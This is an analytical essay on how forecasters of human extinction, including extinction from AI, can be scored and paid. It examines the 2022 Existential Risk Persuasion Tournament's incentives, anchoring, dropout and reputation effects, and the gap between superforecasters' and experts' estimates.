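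Choice matching, which Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, ties an uncheckable question to a checkable one. Each forecaster answers both questions and is paid a weighted average of their own score on the checkable question and the average score of everyone who gave the same answer to the uncheckable one. Because the uncheckable answer determines whose scores count toward their payment, forecasters should choose the answer given by the people whose judgment they trust.

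Suppose a survey pairs the extinction question with one about whether an AI system will reach some milestone next year. People who put the extinction risk above 1% give the milestone a 60% chance, while the others give it 30%. A forecaster who gives it 55% expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 from the worried group's forecast and 0.31 from the other group's, so they score better by joining the worried group. Another forecaster is just as worried about extinction but expects slow progress in the short run, and gives the milestone 35%. Their expected penalties are 0.29 from the worried group's forecast and 0.23 from the other group's, so they score better by denying their real view of extinction.

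The method therefore works only if people's beliefs about the two questions are correlated, and such pairs are hard to find. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw by Zawojska and Krawczyk that paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to pay for reforestation. Only 54% of people in a survey thought that the two would rise together, and up to 25% thought that one would rise as the other fell. For extinction, the checkable question could be about AI progress over the next few years, but if worried and unworried forecasters expect much the same progress, nobody will have a reason to prefer one team to the other based on their scores. The checkable question can also ask forecasters to predict how the rest of the group will answer, as in the version that Karger and colleagues summarise. Organisers could then pay everyone immediately, but they would still need people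 with different views on extinction to make different predictions about the group.

### Using better-informed forecasts in place of the truth

Proxy scoring treats other people's combined forecast as if it were the outcome, so a forecaster who cares only about money should report the combined forecast they expect.

Whether a forecaster's best guess of the combined forecast matches their own belief depends on what the others know. If the combined forecast will reflect everything the forecaster knows and more, their best guess of it is what they believe now, because they can't predict which way the extra information will move it. If they know something the others won't discover, their best guess leaves that information out. Proxy scoring therefore works only if forecasters regard the crowd as better informed than they are. Lehmann notes that the method's inventors accept that it doesn't guarantee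 honesty in theory.

Proxy scoring has done well on unlikely events with known answers, and organisers could use it for extinction immediately. But it gives an AI specialist who thinks the crowd has misunderstood the subject a strong incentive to report the crowd's number. Proxy scoring may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for motivating them. Atanasov and colleagues (2023), whose work Lehmann reviews, scored forecasters by outcomes on resolved questions and by proxy on unresolved ones. In data from two earlier tournaments, the combined score predicted people's eventual accuracy better than their record to date, especially when few questions had resolved. But in one of the two datasets, the proxy scores alone had hardly any predictive value.

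Surrogate scoring, which Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed, tries to correct for the proxy's mistakes. Organisers use other people's forecasts to produce a provisional yes-or-no answer, and they estimate how often such answers are wrong. Suppose the provisional answer is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. When it is "no", the corrected penalty is

(0.9 × penalty for "no" − 0.1 × penalty for "yes") / 0.8

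The formula for a provisional "yes" is the same with the two penalties swapped. Averaged over the mistakes, the corrected penalty equals the penalty based on the real outcome, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by answering honestly, as they do on an ordinary question.

Of the methods here, surrogate scoring seems the least suited to extinction questions, because organisers have to estimate the error rate from patterns of agreement across many similar questions. That may be possible with hundreds of questions about elections or product launches, but there are at most a handful of related questions about human extinction, such as extinction from AI or from an engineered pandemic. Forecasters may also be wrong about all of them for the same reason.

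Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that settles itself. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts before giving their own. The market has a small chance of closing after each forecast. When it closes, the organisers pay forecasters according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the last forecast as the standard. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end for that standard to be reliable.

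If the market stands at 1% and moves to r by the time it closes, a forecaster who raised it from 1% to 3% receives

r × ln(0.03/0.01) + (1 − r) × ln(0.97/0.99)

That comes to a gain of about 0.0076 if the market closes at 2.5%, and a loss of about 0.0092 if later forecasters push it back to 1%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast receives nothing, so forecasters earn less by all giving the same number than by reporting honestly. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, where a group can collect prizes by agreeing on a number that carries no information.

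The design also addresses the pull toward a shared figure, which reciprocal scoring doesn't. Srinivasan and colleagues confirm that paying people to agree with someone who can't see their forecast gives them a reason to hedge toward the common starting belief. In their market, the last forecaster sees everyone's forecasts, so a persuasive minority view can survive to the end. But this gives forecasters a new reason to mislead those who come later. If a forecaster could move the market all the way from 1% to 10%, they would earn 0.144, while moving it down to 0.1% would earn only 0.007. When the starting probability is low, a forecaster with that much influence therefore gains far more from exaggerating the risk than from playing it down.

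The remedy is to have enough later forecasters, each with independent information, that no one person has much influence. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a formula for how many are enough. If each forecaster's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, 71 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that the gap between a forecaster's belief and the final forecast they expect stays below 0.1 percentage points. If the evidence points the right way only 55% of the time, 919 are enough. Fewer might also be enough in each case. The XPT had 169 participants in all, and for someone who believes 0.38%, an error of 0.1 percentage points is more than a quarter of their estimate.

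Nobody knows how often an argument about extinction supports the correct answer, and the market also depends on forecasters sharing starting beliefs, which the XPT's participants apparently didn't. The assumption of independence looks even weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues require that, once the true answer is fixed, one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Forecasters who form their views from the same published arguments don't meet that condition, and adding more such forecasters moves the last forecast closer to what those arguments imply, whether or not they are sound.

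Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. Lehmann found two experiments on simpler markets that pay according to their own closing price. In one, by Ahlstrom-Vij, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But few participants passed a check on whether they understood the rules, so they may not have noticed any difference between the two markets. In the other, by Slamka and colleagues, 78 people traded in three kinds of self-resolving market and an ordinary one. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse, and on yes-or-no questions none did better than chance.

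## What the 2022 extinction tournament paid its forecasters for

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say about extinction by 2100. Participants also gave their own beliefs, without payment, and the organisers published these as the headline extinction probabilities.

### The payments

Karger described the scheme in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. For questions with near deadlines, the organisers set aside part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. For later deadlines, they asked each participant for three numbers: their own belief, and predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say. Participants earned more the closer each prediction came to that group's answers, which they couldn't see.

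The organisers advertised total pay of $2,000 to $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Someone who worked the minimum hours and received $2,000 would earn between $42 and $56 an hour.

| What participants supplied | What the reward depended on |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasts for 2024 and 2030 | Accuracy, once the answers were known |
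| Own belief about later years | Nothing |
| Prediction of the superforecasters' answers | Closeness to those answers |
| Prediction of the experts' answers | Closeness to those answers |
| Written reasons | Persuasiveness, combined with accurate predictions of others |
| Time | Level of engagement |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the bonus for written reasons went to people who both persuaded others and accurately predicted others' answers. Requiring both makes it harder to win with rhetoric alone. It also gives participants an extra reason to persuade, because others' answers are easier to predict once they share the participant's view. Even so, few people changed their minds.

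According to Hadshar and the institute, reciprocal scoring covered the years after 2030. The question about extinction by 2030 was therefore apparently among those paid for accuracy, though nobody could collect the bonus if extinction happened. A forecaster who cared only about money should have answered zero, but the gain from doing so was tiny. Suppose each unit of score was worth $10,000, and a forecaster believed the AI specialists' median of 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030. Answering zero would have gained them about 0.04 cents under the Brier score and about $2 under the logarithmic score.

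The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, 200 times lower than the specialists', and a few cents or dollars can't plausibly explain that difference. The specialists' median was about 37 times the superforecasters' for 2050 and about eight times for 2100, so the gap kept shrinking between 2050 and 2100 even though the payment scheme was the same for both.

### Two descriptions of the same numbers

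Hadshar and the institute describe the XPT's forecasts as "incentivized" and say this is one way they differ from expert surveys. They also call the forecasts the first incentivized public forecasts from superforecasters on extinction from AI. Karger said in the same interview that the tournament report focuses mainly on the unincentivised beliefs.

The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the question and the second to the answer. Participants' pay on the AI extinction question depended on how well they predicted a group of specialists' answers. This gave them some reason to study the specialists' arguments, which may have improved their own beliefs. But they could enter 0.01% or 30% as their own belief without affecting their pay. The 3% and 0.38% medians come from these stated beliefs. A reader who sees the word "incentivized" beside them will probably assume, wrongly,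 that participants were paid for the accuracy of these numbers.

The payment also can't have influenced those beliefs in the ways that worried the designers of earlier schemes. In ordinary reciprocal scoring, a forecaster gives one answer and has to choose between what they believe and what will win the prize. The XPT's participants could give their own belief and their guess about other people as separate answers, so being honest didn't reduce their chance of winning. They also predicted each of the two groups separately, so they didn't have to hedge between them.

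In principle, a participant could have gained by misreporting their own belief to move the group's answer toward their prediction, since their belief counted toward that answer. In practice, one person barely moves the median of 88 superforecasters and doesn't move the median of about 30 AI specialists much.

The design did not pay forecasters for being right about the long run. Karger focused on their unpaid beliefs partly to allow comparison with earlier studies of existential risk, which had simply asked experts what they thought. He also stressed that paying people to predict others' views works only if those views are worth predicting. Someone paid to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject might do best to say 50%.

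Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that top forecasters predict one another's answers, but the XPT also paid people to predict specialists' answers. This was a weakness because anyone who knew that AI specialists tend to worry about AI could raise their prediction of the specialists' answer without learning anything about the risk.

### Whether the predictions leaked into the beliefs

People who have just thought about one number tend to give a second number close to it, even when the first is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. A participant who had just predicted that experts would say 5% might then have given a higher figure for their own belief than they otherwise would have.

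People's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public for the XPT, the median estimate was 5% when the researchers asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave different examples. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A commenter agreed but pointed out that an effect could be much smaller than a factor of nearly a million and still be large. An effect a thousand times weaker would still change the estimates by a factor of several hundred.

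But anchoring on the paid predictions should have brought the two groups closer, since everyone predicted both groups' answers. Suppose that without anchoring the AI specialists would have said 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, and that everyone could predict these figures. The midpoint in log-odds is about 1.1%. If each person moved a fifth of the way toward that midpoint, the specialists would say 2.4% and the superforecasters 0.47%, and the ratio between them would fall from eight to about five. If this happened in the XPT, the real disagreement was larger than the published one.

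The pull would be weaker if participants misjudged the others. If a worried specialist believes 10% and expects everyone else to say 8%, the prediction barely moves their belief, and the gap between worried people and sceptics stays where it was. The gap would widen only if the predictions were more extreme than the beliefs, with worried people expecting others to be even more worried than they are and sceptics expecting others to be even more sceptical.

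The material that came with the AI question included a more obvious anchor, a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. These anchors may have influenced forecasts more than a number participants had just made up, but they have nothing to do with the payments. Both groups had the same list, so it could explain the gap between them only if they reacted to it differently.

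### Who predicted the others best

The institute calls the ability to predict other participants' answers "intersubjective accuracy". Participants who were better at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar and the institute report that this held among both superforecasters and experts, and that superforecasters predicted others' answers better overall. They compare each group's median beliefs with those of its best-scoring fifth.

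| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | All AI specialists | Top-scoring AI specialists (5 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

Among the top scorers, the specialists' median estimate for extinction is less than three times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for the full groups. But only five specialists are among the top scorers, so their median is one person's estimate.

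In their 2025 journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues also report that participants who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Hadshar and the institute come close to concluding that the lower forecasts are better. They consider it plausible that intersubjective accuracy goes with accuracy in general. If it does, they say, readers would have a reason to give more weight to the high scorers, and so to lower estimates of risk. They add that the method is new and that the link with long-range accuracy is unproven.

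### How projection can look like insight

That inference is flawed because people can score well without knowing anything about the risk or the other forecasters. Suppose five people have the beliefs in the table below, so the median is 1%. Each assumes that everyone else thinks as they do, so they give their own belief as their prediction of the median.

| Own belief, also given as the prediction | Error in percentage points | Error as a ratio |
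| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04% | 0.96 | 25 times too low |
| 0.2% | 0.8 | 5 times too low |
| 1% | 0 | none |
| 5% | 4 | 5 times too high |
| 25% | 24 | 25 times too high |

The person in the middle gets a perfect score. All five used the same method, which involved no insight into anybody else. The scores would be the same whether the true risk was one in a million or one in two, because the calculation doesn't include it.

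The table also shows how low estimates can look better than high ones for arithmetical reasons alone. If the median is 1%, an estimate that is too low can miss it by at most one percentage point, while one that is too high can miss it by up to 99. In the example, the two sceptics miss by an average of 0.88 points and the two worried people by an average of 14. Measured as a ratio, the errors on the two sides are the same size. So a scoring formula based on differences between probabilities would make good scores correlate with low estimates even if everybody simply projected their own view.

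Projection would produce Karger and colleagues' finding that strongly concerned participants overestimated other people's forecasts, since these participants were above the median themselves and would expect others to give similar forecasts. If projection is the cause, the most sceptical participants should have underestimated other people's forecasts by a similar factor. The organisers could check this with the answers they already have.

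Projection alone, however, wouldn't have put the highest-scoring superforecasters at the top on the question of extinction from AI by 2100. The XPT's participants had to predict two groups' answers, and someone who gave their own belief as both predictions would score best with a belief between the two medians. That would be about 1.1% if the error is a ratio, or 1.7% if it is the squared difference in percentage points. Those superforecasters had a median belief of 0.088%, below both groups' medians.

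It could still have put them ahead of many specialists. With squared percentage points, a person who believes 0.088% and projects it onto both groups beats anyone who does the same with a belief above about 3.3%, which could cover nearly half the AI specialists. But to beat other superforecasters, who were mostly closer to the targets, the top scorers probably needed to know that others were more worried than they were. (The scores seem to combine many questions, so their performance on this one may have been less impressive.)

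Knowing what the other side believes deserves some credit, because someone who knows it may also have understood the other side's arguments. A sceptic who has understood the case for worry and still rejects it is more persuasive than one who hasn't. But forecasters can also learn what others believe without understanding their arguments. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may just know what their friends think.

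Even without projection, it takes two steps to infer that someone who predicts people well is also right about extinction. First, people who predict others well would have to be better at forecasting near-term events, for which Hadshar and the institute cite some evidence. Second, good near-term forecasters would have to be better at judging extinction over a century, for which there is hardly any evidence. If each step had a correlation of 0.3 and nothing else linked skill at predicting people to accuracy about extinction, the correlation between the two would be 0.09, and that skill would account for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

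A fairer test would compare participants who hold the same belief. If two people both say 1% and one of them predicts the others' answers much better, their distance from the median can't explain the difference. If the better predictor in such pairs also tends to do better on questions with known answers, intersubjective accuracy measures something useful. If not, its correlation with low estimates mostly reflects how close participants' own beliefs were to the median.

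### Dropout and fading effort

These rewards matter only to forecasters who stay in the tournament, and many dropped out. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rate at about 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The commenter suggested that a long forecasting tournament is an odd thing for an expert to join, while superforecasters already see such contests as part of their identity. Experts who join anyway might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

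The organisers advertised one pay scale for everybody, but a few thousand dollars is worth less to a well-paid AI researcher with a demanding job than to a retired person who forecasts as a hobby. In writing about plans for a second tournament, Avital Morris and the institute list recruiting and retaining busy professionals among the practical lessons of the first, which they call a "demanding multi-month marathon".

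It isn't clear how much the dropouts affected the published medians. The experts' figure for extinction from AI comes from 29 of the tournament's 32 AI specialists. If half of the 80 experts left and only those who stayed counted, then at most three AI specialists left, along with about 38 of the other 48 experts. That is hard to believe, so probably either the medians include answers from people who quit partway through, or the 51% refers to a larger group that started the tournament. In the first case, some of the expert forecasts reflect much less than four months of thought.

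The people who stayed also had problems. One participant commented under the announcement that everything took longer than expected, and that a single early forecast about pandemics had taken around 90 minutes. The persuasion stages covered 59 questions, many with several deadlines. Someone who put in the minimum of 36 to 48 hours would have had well under an hour for each question, including reading and answering other people's arguments. The commenter often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. They also felt no real connection with their teammates, whom they described as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant said they carried on because they had committed to it, wanted to see more forecasting in the world, and wanted the money.

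Anonymity makes collusion harder, but it also weakens the sense of obligation that keeps volunteers working after they lose interest.

The rewards for discussion seem to have been weakest when the organisers most needed it, which was once superforecasters and experts could talk to each other. One participant said that by then people had been taking part for months and the rule requiring them to post in the forum no longer applied. This participant thought fading effort had contributed to the lack of agreement but considered other causes stronger, including biases on both sides and strong team identities that made people stubborn. Another participant thought the persuasion stages had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, though they went on for nearly three months.

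Low effort better explains why the gap between superforecasters and experts persisted than why it existed. People who stop reading each other's arguments keep the views they started with, and the two groups started with different views.

When Rodriguez asked about the level of engagement, Karger defended it, saying that one can always complain that a study's participants should have thought for longer, and that the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than other studies of these topics had. The institute's follow-up project on AI gives a rough idea of what more effort would have done. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. Karger thought they understood one another's arguments by the end, but the concerned group still put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The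 extra hours barely narrowed their disagreement, though the project set out to study people who disagreed sharply, so they may have been harder to move than the XPT's participants.

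## Reputation when no score will come

Nobody paid the XPT's participants for their own beliefs about extinction, but what they say about it can still affect what colleagues, employers and funders think of them. These effects on reputation arrive long before 2100, and they seem to favor low forecasts. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to fault a forecaster who put the chance at 0.1%, but every year that it doesn't happen, people can cite humanity's survival against one who said 10%.

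### How much a quiet decade should count

A careful audience would hardly count a few years of survival against a forecaster who had given a high chance of extinction. Suppose that in 2022 one person put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, and that both thought the yearly risk was constant. The first forecast implies a 99.99% chance of surviving the next ten years (0.999 to the power 10/78), and the second implies 98.7% (0.9 to the same power). Ten years of survival therefore favour the lower forecast by a factor of about 1.01, the ratio of those two probabilities.

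The table shows how far an audience should move if it began by thinking that either forecast was equally likely to be right.

| Forecasts compared | Humanity survives until | Factor in favour of the lower forecast | Audience's new confidence in the lower forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% and 10% by 2100 | 2032 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 0.1% and 10% by 2100 | 2100 | 1.11 | 52.6% |
| 0.38% and 3% by 2100 | 2100 | 1.03 | 50.7% |
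| 0.1% and 50% by 2030 | 2030 | 2.0 | 67% |

Survival is weak evidence because worried forecasters expected it too. Only people who give high probabilities of extinction by near dates stand to lose much credit. Surviving the early years is even weaker evidence if the risk comes mostly in later decades. The XPT's AI specialists and superforecasters both gave such low probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030 that survival to that year will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.0002.

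People deciding which forecasters to trust would do better to look at accuracy on questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the questions that resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to trust one group over the other.

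Real audiences may be less careful. If people treat each year without extinction as a failed prediction, forecasters who gave high probabilities lose credit they should have kept, and anyone who cares about their reputation has a reason to give a low probability.

### Blending in and standing out

The reputation model in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes forecasters who want to look well informed. Everyone starts with the same belief about a quantity such as economic growth, and each forecaster also gets a private clue. The market later compares the forecasts with the real figure to judge who gets good clues.

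Suppose the shared belief is 2% growth, a forecaster's private clue points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 4%. A market that trusts forecasters would work backwards from 4% and conclude that the clue was 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so a clue of 6% will probably look inaccurate. The forecaster would rather have the market think the clue was 4%, and can achieve this by forecasting 3%. In general, if an honest forecaster gives the private clue a weight of w, one trying to impress a trusting market gives it w².

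The trick stops working once the market expects it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then can't convey everything forecasters know. In the simplest case, the market learns only whether the forecaster's clue was above or below the shared belief. Extinction forecasts could end up just as coarse if listeners take both 5% and 20% to mean "worried".

Nobody can check an extinction forecast against the outcome in time to judge the forecaster, but Ottaviani and Sørensen mention that a market can also judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with other people's. Forecasters can therefore still feel pressure to agree with their colleagues. A superforecaster who thinks the risk is higher than their peers' 0.4% would report less than they believe, and an AI specialist who thinks it is lower than their peers' 10% would report more.

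Forecasters who are confident in their own ability have a reason to make bold forecasts instead of blending in. People with good information move further from the shared belief than people with poor information, so a bold forecast can look like a sign of talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute this argument to a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole. In that model the market never observes the outcome, so it fits extinction questions better than the model of blending in does. The incentive can push forecasts in either direction, because a bold forecast could be 30% from a worried specialist or one in a million from a sceptic.

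The evidence for these models comes from forecasts that somebody eventually checked. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which higher forecasts tended to be too high and lower ones too low, a sign of exaggeration. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory test of the reputation model. Participants reported more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, although some of their behaviour didn't fit it. If the same holds outside the laboratory, an audience that is nearly sure of humanity's survival would tempt forecasters to say what it expects to hear.

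### Contests for first place

Many forecasters build their reputations in contests. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). A forecaster who wants such a prize cares more about rank than average score.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model shows how this encourages exaggeration. With many contestants and a prize for the closest answer, a forecaster gains by moving away from the crowd, because fewer people will share the prize if an unusual answer proves right. In the growth example, the honest forecast was 4%, and the contest forecast is about 4.5%. People do play this way in real contests. For example, Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest, who modelled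 the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A clear leader should instead stay closer to rivals' forecasts. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and rivals who know nothing and say 50%. If the true probabilities are all 90% and there are at least 32 events, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by saying 70% than by staying close to 90%. Saying 70% is somewhat less accurate but reduces the chance of losing through bad luck. Forecasters with an established reputation may therefore stay closer to their rivals than newcomers do.

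Suppose 100 contestants all say 0% for a survivable disaster that has a 2% chance of happening. Each has a 1% chance of winning the tie. Anyone who switches to 5% will win alone if the disaster happens, which doubles their chance to 2%. The contest therefore rewards a few people for giving a higher forecast than the rest. If the disaster is extinction, nobody can collect the prize for predicting it, so the best strategy is to give the lowest number.

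The XPT offered no such prize for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Contests could have affected those forecasts only through habits people had picked up elsewhere, and superforecasters had spent more time in contests than most experts.

### Fame after the disaster

Outside tournaments, people often look back at forecasts only after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists examples from the press, including a 2008 New York Times article headlined "Dr. Doom". After the financial crisis, the economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. Forecasters can also be punished for failing to warn. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people, though the scientists later won their appeal.

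If people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which one forecaster makes the best possible predictions and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of them. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. This reversal happens when outcomes are hard to predict, but a good forecaster with strong evidence about what will happen does better even on the extreme cases.

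The cause is the same unequal weighting that distorts payments only survivors can collect, but here it encourages forecasters to overstate the risk instead of understating it. If being right about a disaster earns 20 times as much credit as being right about its absence, a forecaster who believes 3% does best to report 38%, though after extinction nobody would be left to give that credit.

Forecasters who worry about extinction can still become famous without one. An AI accident that killed thousands of people, or progress much faster than most people expected, would make their earlier warnings look wise. They would deserve some credit, since such events are evidence about the larger risk. But if people remembered only the warnings that seemed to come true, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate.

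False alarms would limit that incentive if they damaged a forecaster's reputation. But *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that exaggeration does the forecaster no harm as long as the disaster doesn't happen, because nobody evaluates the forecast. This contradicts the idea that worried forecasters lose credit with each year that passes without a disaster. Which is right depends on the audience, because people reward alarm if they ignore those years and calm if they count them as failed predictions. A forecaster on AI risk probably has listeners of both kinds.

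### Knowing what the audience thinks

An audience can also influence people who aren't trying to manage their reputations. Before Tetlock studied forecasting tournaments, he studied how people think when they expect to justify their views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered confidentially. Others expected to defend their answers in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. About half wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion, and the rest wrote them down afterwards.

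Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who knew their listener's views shifted their own opinions toward them. On a scale from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal, opinions averaged 4.8 when given in confidence, 5.5 when given to a liberal listener and 4.4 when given to a conservative one. People who didn't know the listener's views barely changed their opinions but thought more self-critically. Their notes scored 2.05 on a seven-point scale of how well they recognised and connected different considerations, compared with 1.56 for people who answered in confidence.

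People who had already stated an opinion, by contrast, didn't clearly shift toward the audience, but expecting to defend themselves made their thinking simpler. Their notes scored between 1.32 and 1.47 for complexity, compared with 1.64 for people who had stated an opinion but didn't have to defend it. Those who expected to defend themselves seem to have put their effort into finding reasons why they were right.

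The drift may have been partly sincere. It appeared only when people had time to think before answering, and it shrank when the researchers accounted for the thoughts people had written down. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people tried to understand the listener's point of view and adopted some of it. An expert or superforecaster who drifted toward colleagues this way could honestly report the resulting belief. The National Academies similarly note that accountability to others can change either what analysts say they think or how they actually think.

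The experiment measured political opinions rather than probabilities, and complex thinking isn't always accurate. Still, Tetlock drew similar conclusions decades later, telling Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said the forms that do make people feel answerable to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, without pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

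Neither group in the XPT was in that position. Superforecasters know that their peers admire them for sober, accurate forecasts. One who gave a 10% chance of extinction from AI might seem undisciplined, however good the argument. Many AI experts have colleagues or funders who take the risk seriously, and an expert who said 0.1% might seem to have missed the arguments or to think that everyone's work is pointless. But an AI researcher in a university department where talk of extinction sounds like science fiction has a reason to give a low number.

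Opinions on AI risk clearly go with social circles, but it is hard to tell whether the circles influence forecasts or form among people who already agree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the 11 concerned participants in its follow-up project were experts referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. People who worry about AI look for colleagues who share the worry, and funders choose people whose work they think matters, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody had ever adjusted a forecast to please anyone.

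A better test would compare what the same people say anonymously and under their own names. Anonymity in the XPT should have weakened pressure from outside audiences, but it couldn't remove opinions people had already absorbed from colleagues. Participants also knew whether their teammates were superforecasters or experts.

The order of the tournament's stages may have mattered more than its audience. Participants made their first forecasts alone and then spent months explaining them to other people, much like the people in Tetlock's experiment who stated an opinion before writing down their thoughts. That would help explain why both sides were so stubborn, but not why they disagreed to begin with.

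### When embarrassment is far away

Extinction would leave nobody to reward accurate forecasters, and most arguments based on this fact imply lower forecasts. But Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 article on the XPT that the missing score could also have raised some forecasts, if participants looked for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback was far away. They support this by reporting that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. On this reading, worried experts were restrained on questions that could soon prove them wrong, and followed their theories more freely on questions about 2100.

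Sceptics who are convinced that talk of AI extinction is overblown can also collect evidence that suits them without fear of correction, since no one would be left to score their forecasts if they were wrong. If this explanation is right, each side will keep its view, and only people who were already worried will give higher forecasts.

The pattern could also arise because the risk really grows with time. Suppose that in 2022 a worried expert and a sceptic agreed that AI powerful enough to destroy humanity had a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100. The expert thought such an AI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and the sceptic thought 2%.

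| Extinction from AI | Worried expert | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | Gap as a ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.18 | 10 |
| By 2100 | 16% | 1.6% | 14.4 | 10 |

The expert looks extreme only at the later date if the gap is measured in percentage points, but equally extreme at both dates if it is measured as a ratio. Neither person has responded to feedback.

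In the XPT's medians for extinction from AI, the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters also widens in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio between 2030 and 2100. If near-term feedback had brought the groups together, the ratio should have been smallest for 2030. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the medians cover all the AI specialists, not just those most concerned about AI risk, and the superforecasters may have meant their tiny figure for 2030 as "practically zero".

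Another possibility is that short-range questions have more data. Two people with opposite theories of AI can look at the same trend in benchmark scores and give similar forecasts for next year. They have no such trend for 2100, so their theories affect their forecasts more, even if both weigh the evidence fairly. The finding may also be partly circular. People count as strong proponents of AI risk largely because they think the long-run danger is high, so we should expect their long-range forecasts to be high.

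An experiment could separate feedback from these other explanations by keeping the event and the date the same. Organisers could ask worried and sceptical forecasters about AI milestones two years away, and tell a random half of each group that everyone's results will be published by name. If people drift toward their theories because any embarrassment is far off, the forecasters who expect publicity should give less extreme answers than the others in both groups. If the risk simply grows with time, publicity should make no difference.

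## Whether incentives explain the gap between superforecasters and experts

In the XPT, the AI specialists' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. If that gap arose because extinction forecasts can't be scored, the two groups should have agreed on questions where the organisers could check the answers and pay for accuracy. The gap was smaller on those questions, but it didn't disappear.

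### AI questions with known answers

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament's accuracy prizes covered questions about 2024 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared the forecasts with outcomes on four measures of AI progress: three standard tests for AI systems, which are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

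| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

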